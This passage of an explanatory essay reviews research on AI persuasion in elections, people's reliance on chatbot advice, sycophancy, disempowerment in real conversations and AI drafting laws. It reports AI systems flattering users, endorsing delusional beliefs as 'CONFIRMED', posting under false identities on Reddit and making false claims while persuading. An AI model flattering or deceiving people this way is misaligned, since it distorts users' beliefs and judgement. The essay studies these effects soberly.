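| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the questions | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
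| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | an instruction to use information | about 13 |

None of the people beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to type 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

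So part of the AI's lead came from the format, since word for word it argued no better than the human debaters. They could not paste in prepared text, or even type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser on a doorstep can speak much faster than he types, and the voter can see his face. But people now conduct much of their politics by text message and WhatsApp, where the AI's speed would be an advantage.

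In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years added 6.6 pence to the average donation, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 added 21.3 pence. Because the money was real, this is better evidence than a rating on a scale, but giving up a few pence is much easier than changing a vote.

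Most of the persuasive effect faded within a year. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect among those who answered about policy had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

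*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), the best-known summary of the field, combined earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found them about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, well within chance. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because AI can match people and still change minds. Results also varied widely between studies. The model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained 82% of that variation, although the number of studies was small. A finding about a weak model writing one message may therefore not hold for a strong model arguing for fifteen minutes.

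Newer chatbots seem to be more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le found no such advantage in an earlier study with three colleagues. In their August 2025 experiment, however, conversations with four newer models raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chats had a median of seven turns, so some of the difference may come from time and attention.

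### Are people hard to fool?

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most writers on propaganda assume. He says people check a new claim against what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and means well. When unsure, they usually keep their existing opinion. On his reading of the evidence, propaganda and campaign advertising mostly succeed with people who already agree. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier applied this argument to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that false stories were already plentiful and that demand limited their reach, so producing more would change little.

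Much of the trial evidence fits Mercier's view. He has never claimed that arguments cannot change minds, and chatbots did best when they gave reasons and facts. Psychological techniques and personal data helped little. People also respond to signs that a source is untrustworthy. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, a warning that it was politically biased cut its persuasive effect by 28%. The warnings about slanted writing assistants did not reduce the assistants' influence, perhaps because people are more wary of an opponent in an argument than of a tool that is helping them write. Merely learning that a machine wrote a message makes little difference to how persuasive it is. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no significant change,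 even though nearly all participants believed the label.

Participants in the 2026 trials could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which is much harder for him to explain. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. People can check a claim against what they know only if they know something about it, and few can check a figure for hospital spending from memory, let alone 37 such figures in fourteen minutes. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

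This also makes it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. A listener who can in principle inspect every claim is still deceived, whether or not anybody intended it, if a third of the claims are false and the chatbot produces them faster than anyone could check.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker who examined a sample of the model's claims found almost all of them true.

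That is a clear case of beneficial persuasion, and its effect lasted far better than those in the policy trials. Perhaps people do not easily return to their own reasons after hearing a good answer to them. But Costello and other colleagues later tested the reverse, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether this persuasion does good or harm depends on what the model argues for and whether its claims are true.

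### Outside the survey

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more realistic experiment, using AI accounts on r/changemyview without telling the forum's users. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and give a "delta" to anyone who changes it. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts claimed to be a sexual assault survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

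According to a draft of the results, the AI accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry over the lack of consent, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

The experiment avoids one weakness of the laboratory trials, because these users were not paid and thought they were talking to people. But unlike most voters, they had come to the forum to have their views challenged. The comparison with human commenters was not randomised, and no journal reviewed the draft. Users also award deltas publicly, so a delta may not reflect what they privately believe. Because the accounts used false identities, much of the effect was manipulation by any ordinary standard, and the experiment is a poor guide to what honest argument could do.

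Most people never visit such a forum, so a campaign has to reach them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory trials pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance. The researchers found that, among 10,417 participants, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. They then simulated the cost of getting voters' attention and estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

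Chatbots were therefore cheaper but much harder to expand than traditional methods, because a campaign can't recruit another million people to argue with its chatbot for ten minutes as easily as it can buy another million television viewers. Better models reduce the cost per conversion but don't remove this obstacle.

The obstacle matters much less for a company whose assistant people already use, because those users start the conversations themselves and may stay for hours. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who went through his whole midterm ballot with ChatGPT one September evening. The chatbot offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose but declined to tell him how to vote. A slanted assistant would have had the same opportunity to influence his choices.

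### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Before the elections of 2024, the main fear was fake recordings of politicians. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the 78 were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, though it warned there was too little data to be sure.

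These findings are good evidence that the predicted flood of deepfakes did not decide elections in 2024. They provide little evidence about chatbots that make political arguments, which few campaigns were using. But voters had started to consult chatbots on their own. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated from a survey that about 13% of eligible British voters had asked one for political information in the week before the July 2024 general election. In their accompanying experiments, people learned as much from a chatbot as from searching the web.

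Chatbot use had grown by the midterm elections of November 2026. About half of American adults reported using chatbots, and 42% of those users searched for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by NPR. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races, which get little news coverage. If the results from Massachusetts apply here, slanted chatbot answers could have the most influence in these races.

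Before the midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested the accuracy of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by asking them voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were out of date or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or a required step, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had partly used a channel meant for software developers. The testers said they had compared that channel with the public website and found similar results.

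The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, reported that chatbots rejected election conspiracy theories even when researchers pressed them, though about a third of answers contained at least one factual error, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026).

None of these tests measured whether a chatbot changed anyone's choice of candidate. They do suggest that chatbots can affect elections in a way persuasion trials don't measure, because a voter who trusts a wrong registration deadline can miss the chance to vote even if her views stay the same.

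### From one conversation to an electorate

A rough calculation connects the trials to elections. The change in a whole electorate's average opinion is

average change = shift per person × share of voters reached × share of the shift that lasts

As an illustration, suppose a campaign's chatbot reaches 5% of voters and shifts them by 4 points, and 40% of that shift lasts until election day. The average across all voters then moves by 0.05 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. If half the electorate instead uses one assistant with the same slant, the average moves by 0.8 points.

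| Illustrative case | Shift | Reach | Lasting share | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot | 4 points | 5% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Twice as persuasive | 8 points | 5% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Nothing fades | 4 points | 5% | 100% | 0.20 |
| One slanted assistant | 4 points | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Two assistants with opposite slants | 4 points each way | 30% and 20% | 40% | 0.16 |

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the result. Reach matters most because it has the most room to grow. Raising it from 5% of voters to 50% would multiply the result by ten. Persistence can rise only from 40% to 100%, which would multiply the result by two and a half. Using the most persuasive chatbot in the 2025 estimates, at 15.9 points, would multiply it by four. Most research has studied the size of the shift, which is the easiest factor to measure in a laboratory.

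A shift of 0.8 points could decide a close election. If voters were spread evenly along the scale, it would move 0.8% of them across the midpoint. In a two-way race, each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the margin would change by 1.6 percentage points. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 by less than 0.8 points each. Fewer voters would switch if the electorate were polarised, and a shift this small would not change the result of a landslide.

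The calculation assumes one conversation per person. People who ask an assistant about politics every week might be persuaded again before the effect fades, or they might stop listening. Nobody yet knows which is more likely, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future work. The calculation also assumes the assistant pushes everyone in the same direction. Researchers in the trials instructed their chatbots to do this, but OpenAI says it monitors its models to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral.

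AI assistants that favour opposing sides at least partly offset each other, as rival campaigns do. In the last row of the table, 30% of voters use an assistant that favours one side and 20% use one that favours the other, so only the 10-point difference in reach moves the average. But if people choose assistants that favour their own side, each side may grow more confident while the average stays the same. Rafael Batista, who studies AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a voter may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

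Opposing campaigns also cancel each other out only if they are real rivals. If two campaigns rent the same model, its developer can decide which positions it will argue for and how well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then go to the company supplying the model, even if every campaign had equal access to it. If several leading assistants shared a slant, nothing with similar reach would counter it.

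## How relying on AI changes judgement and choice

In the persuasion trials, researchers told the chatbots to change people's minds. Most people use chatbots for things like advice about a rash or help with a report, and the answers can change what they do even if nobody set out to influence them. They may rely on the chatbot, using its answer in place of their own search or reasoning. They may also delegate, letting the system make or carry out a decision for them.

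### Taking a chatbot's advice

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested how often people act on a chatbot's personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to talk about a hobby. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done since.

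Of those who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who received suggestions even though they hadn't asked for help with a problem. No group talked to a friend or thought alone for 20 minutes instead, so we can't tell how many people would have done the same thing without the AI. The answers are also self-reported, and someone who already meant to exercise more may count one walk as following advice.

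Although the researchers had told participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, participants followed it more than 60% of the time when an AI grader rated it as high-stakes. Among those who called their problem very severe, 62% followed it. Luettgau and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the risk. A more charitable interpretation is that participants followed the advice because it was sensible. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, a filter stopped those from reaching anyone, and they were no more common when the stakes were high. But participants couldn't have known this beforehand, and following a worse chatbot's advice as readily would be dangerous.

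Giving GPT-4o personal details about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the chatbot had only a few questionnaire answers, and an assistant with a year of stored conversations might have a larger effect. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the badly justified advice, but this protects people only when they can recognise a bad reason.

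The advice did little for people's well-being. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Well-being is also hard to improve with a single conversation, since even good advice, such as advice about a pension, may not make people happier within three weeks.

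Advice from a chatbot may still be better than the alternatives. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked chatbot answers higher for effectiveness and warmth than the top-voted replies to people seeking advice on Reddit.

### Accepting wrong answers and learning less

In the advice trial, there was usually no right answer to check against. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School used puzzles with right answers in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

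In the first of three experiments, 121 people answered seven such questions alone and 238 had a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with equal confidence. People consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator to do a sum, where the person still controls the reasoning.

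The 79.8% figure overstates how far the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. Those who chose to consult it also tended to trust AI more. The randomised comparison avoids both problems. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. With a chatbot available, they got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so a wrong chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

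The same numbers show why relying on it can be reasonable. If p is the share of questions the chatbot gets right, and people treat it the same way however accurate it is, then

expected score = 71.0% × p + 31.5% × (1 − p)

The average score with the chatbot would equal the 45.8% people scored working alone if the chatbot answered about 36% of questions correctly. Even a chatbot that was wrong on 60% of these puzzles would therefore have improved the average score slightly. Someone who is good at such puzzles has less to gain from using the chatbot and more to lose.

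The chatbot's effect on people's confidence is more worrying than its effect on their accuracy. People who had access to the chatbot reported 77.0% confidence in their answers, compared with 65.3% for those working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly when it happened to give them more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave then tried to weaken the effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, and got 45.5% of those questions right, compared with 64.2% when they had to answer without the chatbot. Outside a laboratory, people seldom find out so quickly that an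 answer was wrong. On the other hand, the puzzles were short, little depended on them, and the researchers had set up the chatbot to give wrong answers far more often than a current model would on such questions.

Relying on AI could also prevent people from learning to work without it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) by having 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and had not worked significantly faster. With about 26 people in each group, the true difference could be much smaller or larger, and a same-day quiz doesn't measure what either group would know after a month on the job.

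A larger experiment suggests that the design of the tool matters. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with their maths practice. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam, taken without it, than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this loss.

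### Flattery and attachment

A chatbot can also change people's judgement by flattering them or agreeing with them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. Reddit's verdicts reflect mostly American norms, so some of these disagreements may not be errors, but the forum is unlikely to have been wrong about half the posts.

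The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. After eight rounds, those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends was half a point lower. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

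Nobody checked whether participants later apologised. All of them had talked to a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the less flattering chatbot making people more conciliatory than they would have been alone. Some participants may also have been right about their quarrels. But the two groups had comparable quarrels and reached different views, so the difference in flattery must have affected at least some people's judgement.

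According to The Decoder, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people the answer came from an AI system removed the effect. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view, though Cheng and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis and did not test it separately. A chatbot that asked how the friend or sister saw the quarrel might therefore have less effect.

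Flattery may also help people become attached to a chatbot. Harari cited the Google engineer Blake Lemoine as an example of what attachment can do. Trials can show whether his case is typical. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers had assigned the type of conversation but not its length, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Two other randomised trials, one by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

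The campaign to save GPT-4o is a better example than Lemoine. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days their protests led the company to restore it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite a second campaign, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

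Their campaign doesn't show that GPT-4o had manipulated them. Flattery may partly explain their loyalty, since OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model in April 2025 for being too flattering. But the experts in *When AI Gives Advice* rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so some users may have preferred it because it gave better advice. People also protest when a television series ends, without having lost control of their judgement.

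### Letting an agent choose the options

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as shopping or booking, can affect a person's choice before they begin to make it. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a flat and it shows her five of the 100 available. She chooses freely among the five, but if the agent's criteria are unrelated to what she wants, the chance that her favourite is among them is only 5%. If the criteria match what she wants, the chance is much higher and she has saved a week of viewings. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) calls this control over which options people see, and how the agent presents them, "selection power".

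In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI agents shop in a mock online store and varied the products' position, price, ratings and labels. The agents' purchases depended partly on where a product appeared on the page, and different models favoured different positions. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to prefer those the store endorsed. Sellers could also gain sales by rewording a product description to suit the agent.

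Human shoppers also favour products in certain positions, such as near the top of a page, but their preferences vary, whereas a popular agent could apply the same preference to millions of purchases. No person reviewed the agents' choices in the experiment, so it doesn't show how often a buyer would notice and reject a poor one. Buyers could spot poor choices more easily if the agent listed what it had left out and why, but someone who reads the whole list saves little time by delegating.

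When a government delegates decisions to software, the consequences fall on people who may never have agreed to its use, whereas a bad shortlist of flats mostly harms the person who asked for it.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Participants in all of these experiments were given a topic to discuss or a task. To study how people use AI without such instructions, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers were outside Anthropic, but the company's model did most of the classification.

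The researchers counted a person as disempowered to the extent that she had false beliefs about her situation, made value judgements that were not really her own, or acted against her values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations that had little bearing on this, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential was moderate if a user repeatedly asked the chatbot to judge whether they were a good person, and severe if they trusted only the chatbot's ethical guidance.

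| What the model looked for | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% | 12 |
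| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% | more than 100 |

Severe cases were rare (first row), but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The cases were concentrated in personal subjects, where a mistake can end a friendship or a marriage. About 40% of conversations were about software, which keeps the overall rates low.

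Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude sometimes told them the evidence was "CONFIRMED". It rarely invented facts and far more often endorsed what the user already thought. Other users asked it to write every message in a courtship and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending the next one. Some later told Claude they regretted sending what it had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

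These rates are rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that called everything "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people rated as none, mild or moderate. Actual harm is probably undercounted, since many users who regret a message never return to say so. Claude's users also differ from ChatGPT's, so the rates may not apply to ChatGPT.

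In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings, while those who had sent a message they regretted gave much lower ones. Unlike users who regret a message, users who still hold a false belief don't know they have anything to complain about.

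In this second set, problematic conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Models may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in them. As models make fewer ordinary mistakes, people may also have less reason to rate other conversations, so problematic ones would make up a larger share of the sample.

### When influence serves autonomy

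Autonomy means making decisions based on one's own reasons and values. Changing someone's mind does not by itself reduce their autonomy. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that her landlord must return her deposit has more control over her life, even if she would never have thought to ask for it back. The chatbot conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories also helped people act on more accurate beliefs.

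Losing a skill doesn't necessarily reduce autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. She still decides where to go. Losing the ability to decide what she wants or to recognise bad advice would be different, because she would need those abilities to notice that something had gone wrong. Results on programming quizzes therefore matter less for autonomy than the finding that people became more confident while following wrong answers.

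This definition of disempowerment is too broad because it counts any false belief as a loss. A chatbot that gives a museum visitor the wrong opening time by mistake would slightly disempower them. The definition also depends on knowing which values are really someone's own. If a man gives up meat after a long argument with a chatbot, he may have abandoned his values or discovered them. A useful test is whether he would still accept the change if he knew how the chatbot had produced it. He probably would if facts about farming had convinced him, but he might not if he learned that the chatbot agreed with every user about everything.

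The same financial advice can both help and mislead. Many people can't afford a financial adviser, and Blumberg (2026) reports that chatbots generally encourage them to spend less and save more for retirement. But when women, or people who know less about finance, wrote the questions, the chatbots gave recommendations that would leave them with less wealth. A woman who follows this advice may still be better off than with none, but she can't know that a man asking about the same savings might have received a better plan.

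### Consent and the charge of paternalism

An adult's consent to a chatbot's influence might not settle whether others have grounds to object, even if she knows that she is talking to a machine and likes its advice. She can't consent to a slant or a habit of flattery that she doesn't know about, and the ratings of Claude conversations show that people can approve of a chatbot that has misled them.

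A user may also agree to each conversation without agreeing to their combined effect. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the harm usually builds up over a relationship and can't be found in any one reply. A chatbot that always validates its user may gradually teach her to see disagreement as a lack of care, and her friends will then seem harder to get along with. By that point, her wish to continue is partly a result of the chatbot's influence. A user's consent also doesn't cover other people, such as the friend in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who was less likely to get an apology.

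One objection is that overriding an adult's consent for her own good is paternalistic. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not merely to make his own life better. People have long let doctors, priests and spouses make decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them, and say the high ratings could reflect a lasting desire to defer. An outsider who dismisses such a choice as inauthentic claims to know another person's values better than she does.

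Restrictions can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which companion chatbots supported isolated people and, in some cases, eased students' suicidal thoughts. Removing warmth from every reply would take this support away from everyone. Some users would switch to less supervised models, where their problems would be harder to see. Rules for groups labelled vulnerable do a different kind of harm, because people use the label as a reason to ignore what a person says she needs. Children are an exception, and even Xu and colleagues would keep age as one reason for stronger protection, as laws on companion chatbots often do.

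One proposal is for chatbots to adjust to the situation a conversation reveals, without classifying the user. For example, a chatbot might stop reassuring a man who keeps asking it to confirm that his colleagues are plotting against him. This is better targeted than a ban, but the system still has to infer his state of mind from what he types and decide when to disregard his request. This is also paternalism by a company, and it is less visible than a ban.

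The objection is weaker against changing the chatbot than against restricting its user. Developers already influence how flattering a model is when they choose what to reward in training, so every design influences users to some degree. Ordinary training may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, that Anthropic had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the replies it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. A company could instead train a chatbot to ask what the other person in a quarrel might say, and a user who wanted only sympathy could still ask for it.

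Telling people about the influence and then leaving the choice to them would respect their autonomy even more. But warnings did not protect people from slanted writing assistants, and flattery still influenced people who knew the advice came from a machine. Some people will understand this and still prefer the chatbot that agrees with them. Whether to let them is a moral question that more trials can't answer. Protecting the friend who is waiting for an apology would not be paternalistic, but few people would want the law to make someone apologize to her.

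## AI systems that write rules for people and rules for AI

An agent that picks a shortlist of flats narrows one person's options, whereas "regulates us" would literally mean that AI makes rules everyone has to follow. Some governments have begun to use AI in lawmaking, and AI companies use their models to help train new ones. Neither practice is enough to establish the Rule-setting premise, because helping to write a rule is different from having the power to impose it.

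### A ladder of authority

AI's authority over a rule depends on what people still have to do before the rule affects anyone. The table shows four levels, using a town's parking rules as an example.

| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes the text of a parking ban that the council has asked for | Choose the policy, edit the text and vote |
| Recommending | Studies traffic data and proposes a ban outside a school | Accept or reject the proposal |
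| Applying | Fines the owners of cars that break the ban | Hear appeals, and amend the ban if it works badly |
| Changing | Extends the ban to the next street with immediate effect | Find out afterwards and try to reverse it |

Authority increases down the table, but harm doesn't always. For example, software that wrongly fines thousands of drivers does more damage than software that moves a parking ban by ten metres.

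Software already changes some rules without anyone approving each change. On some English motorways, for example, it lowers the speed limit as traffic builds up. Few drivers see this as a threat to self-government, because people decided which limits the software may choose from and engineers can switch it off. The Rule-setting premise would be much more alarming if software could also change the rules that limit its own power.

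### Drafting American regulations

The US Department of Transportation writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft such rules with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of a later meeting. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

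Even if an AI system wrote nine-tenths of a regulation's words, it would only be drafting. Staff would still choose the subject and correct the text, and White House officials would review it. The public can usually comment on a proposed American regulation, and people harmed by the final version can challenge it in court.

But these checks work only if somebody reads the draft carefully. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced at the demonstration looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would become law. An expert would notice that omission at once, but could much more easily miss a wrong figure for the pressure a pipe can bear.

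Faster drafting also leaves less time to check each draft unless the agency hires more reviewers. If an office has 1,000 hours a month for review, going from ten drafts a month to 100 cuts the time for each from 100 hours to ten. After Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Transportation lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, without replacing them.

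In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers even when they earned money for rejecting them. A lawyer with 20 years' experience of pipeline rules should do better than volunteers solving puzzles, at least if she has time. An agency could test its reviewers by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many they catch. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, the AI has more authority in practice than its place on the ladder suggests.

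There is a reasonable case for using the tool anyway. Writing a regulation can take years, and a safety rule protects nobody until it takes effect. People also make mistakes when they write rules. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try these tools, though "with a lot of skepticism". An AI that finds conflicting regulations for an expert to resolve would save time without replacing the expert's judgement. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, thought the plan went well beyond that and compared it to letting a high-school intern write the rules.

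### Recommending laws in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates wants AI to suggest laws as well as draft them. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the system. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*, the system would link federal and local laws to court rulings and track their effects on the economy and society. It would then recommend reforms. The government expects it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* quotes Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's vice president, as saying it "will change how we create laws".

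Suppose an AI system finds that fewer restaurants open after a city raises its restaurant licence fee, and recommends a lower fee. The recommendation assumes that the fee caused the decline, though rents may have risen in the same year. It also assumes that more restaurants are worth the lost revenue, which is a political choice. Officials who see only the recommendation may not realise that the system has made that choice for them.

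The plans have since become more ambitious. A government white paper presented at Davos in January 2026 describes a "unified regulatory digital twin". The law firm Pinsent Masons explains this as a live digital copy of all the country's legislation, regulation and case law. According to the government's legal website, UAE Legislation, the consultancy PwC is helping to design it. In June 2026 the government also announced a federal authority that combines its AI office with other bodies responsible for data and digital government. The authority reports to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

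These plans let AI recommend laws but not enact them. *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025) also describes the scheme as one in which the system recommends updates and people oversee it. But the Emirates have no elected legislature that can reject a law, so oversight means approval by the Cabinet and the ruling families. This approval can keep the software under the government's control without giving residents any more say over their laws.

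### Albania's AI "minister"

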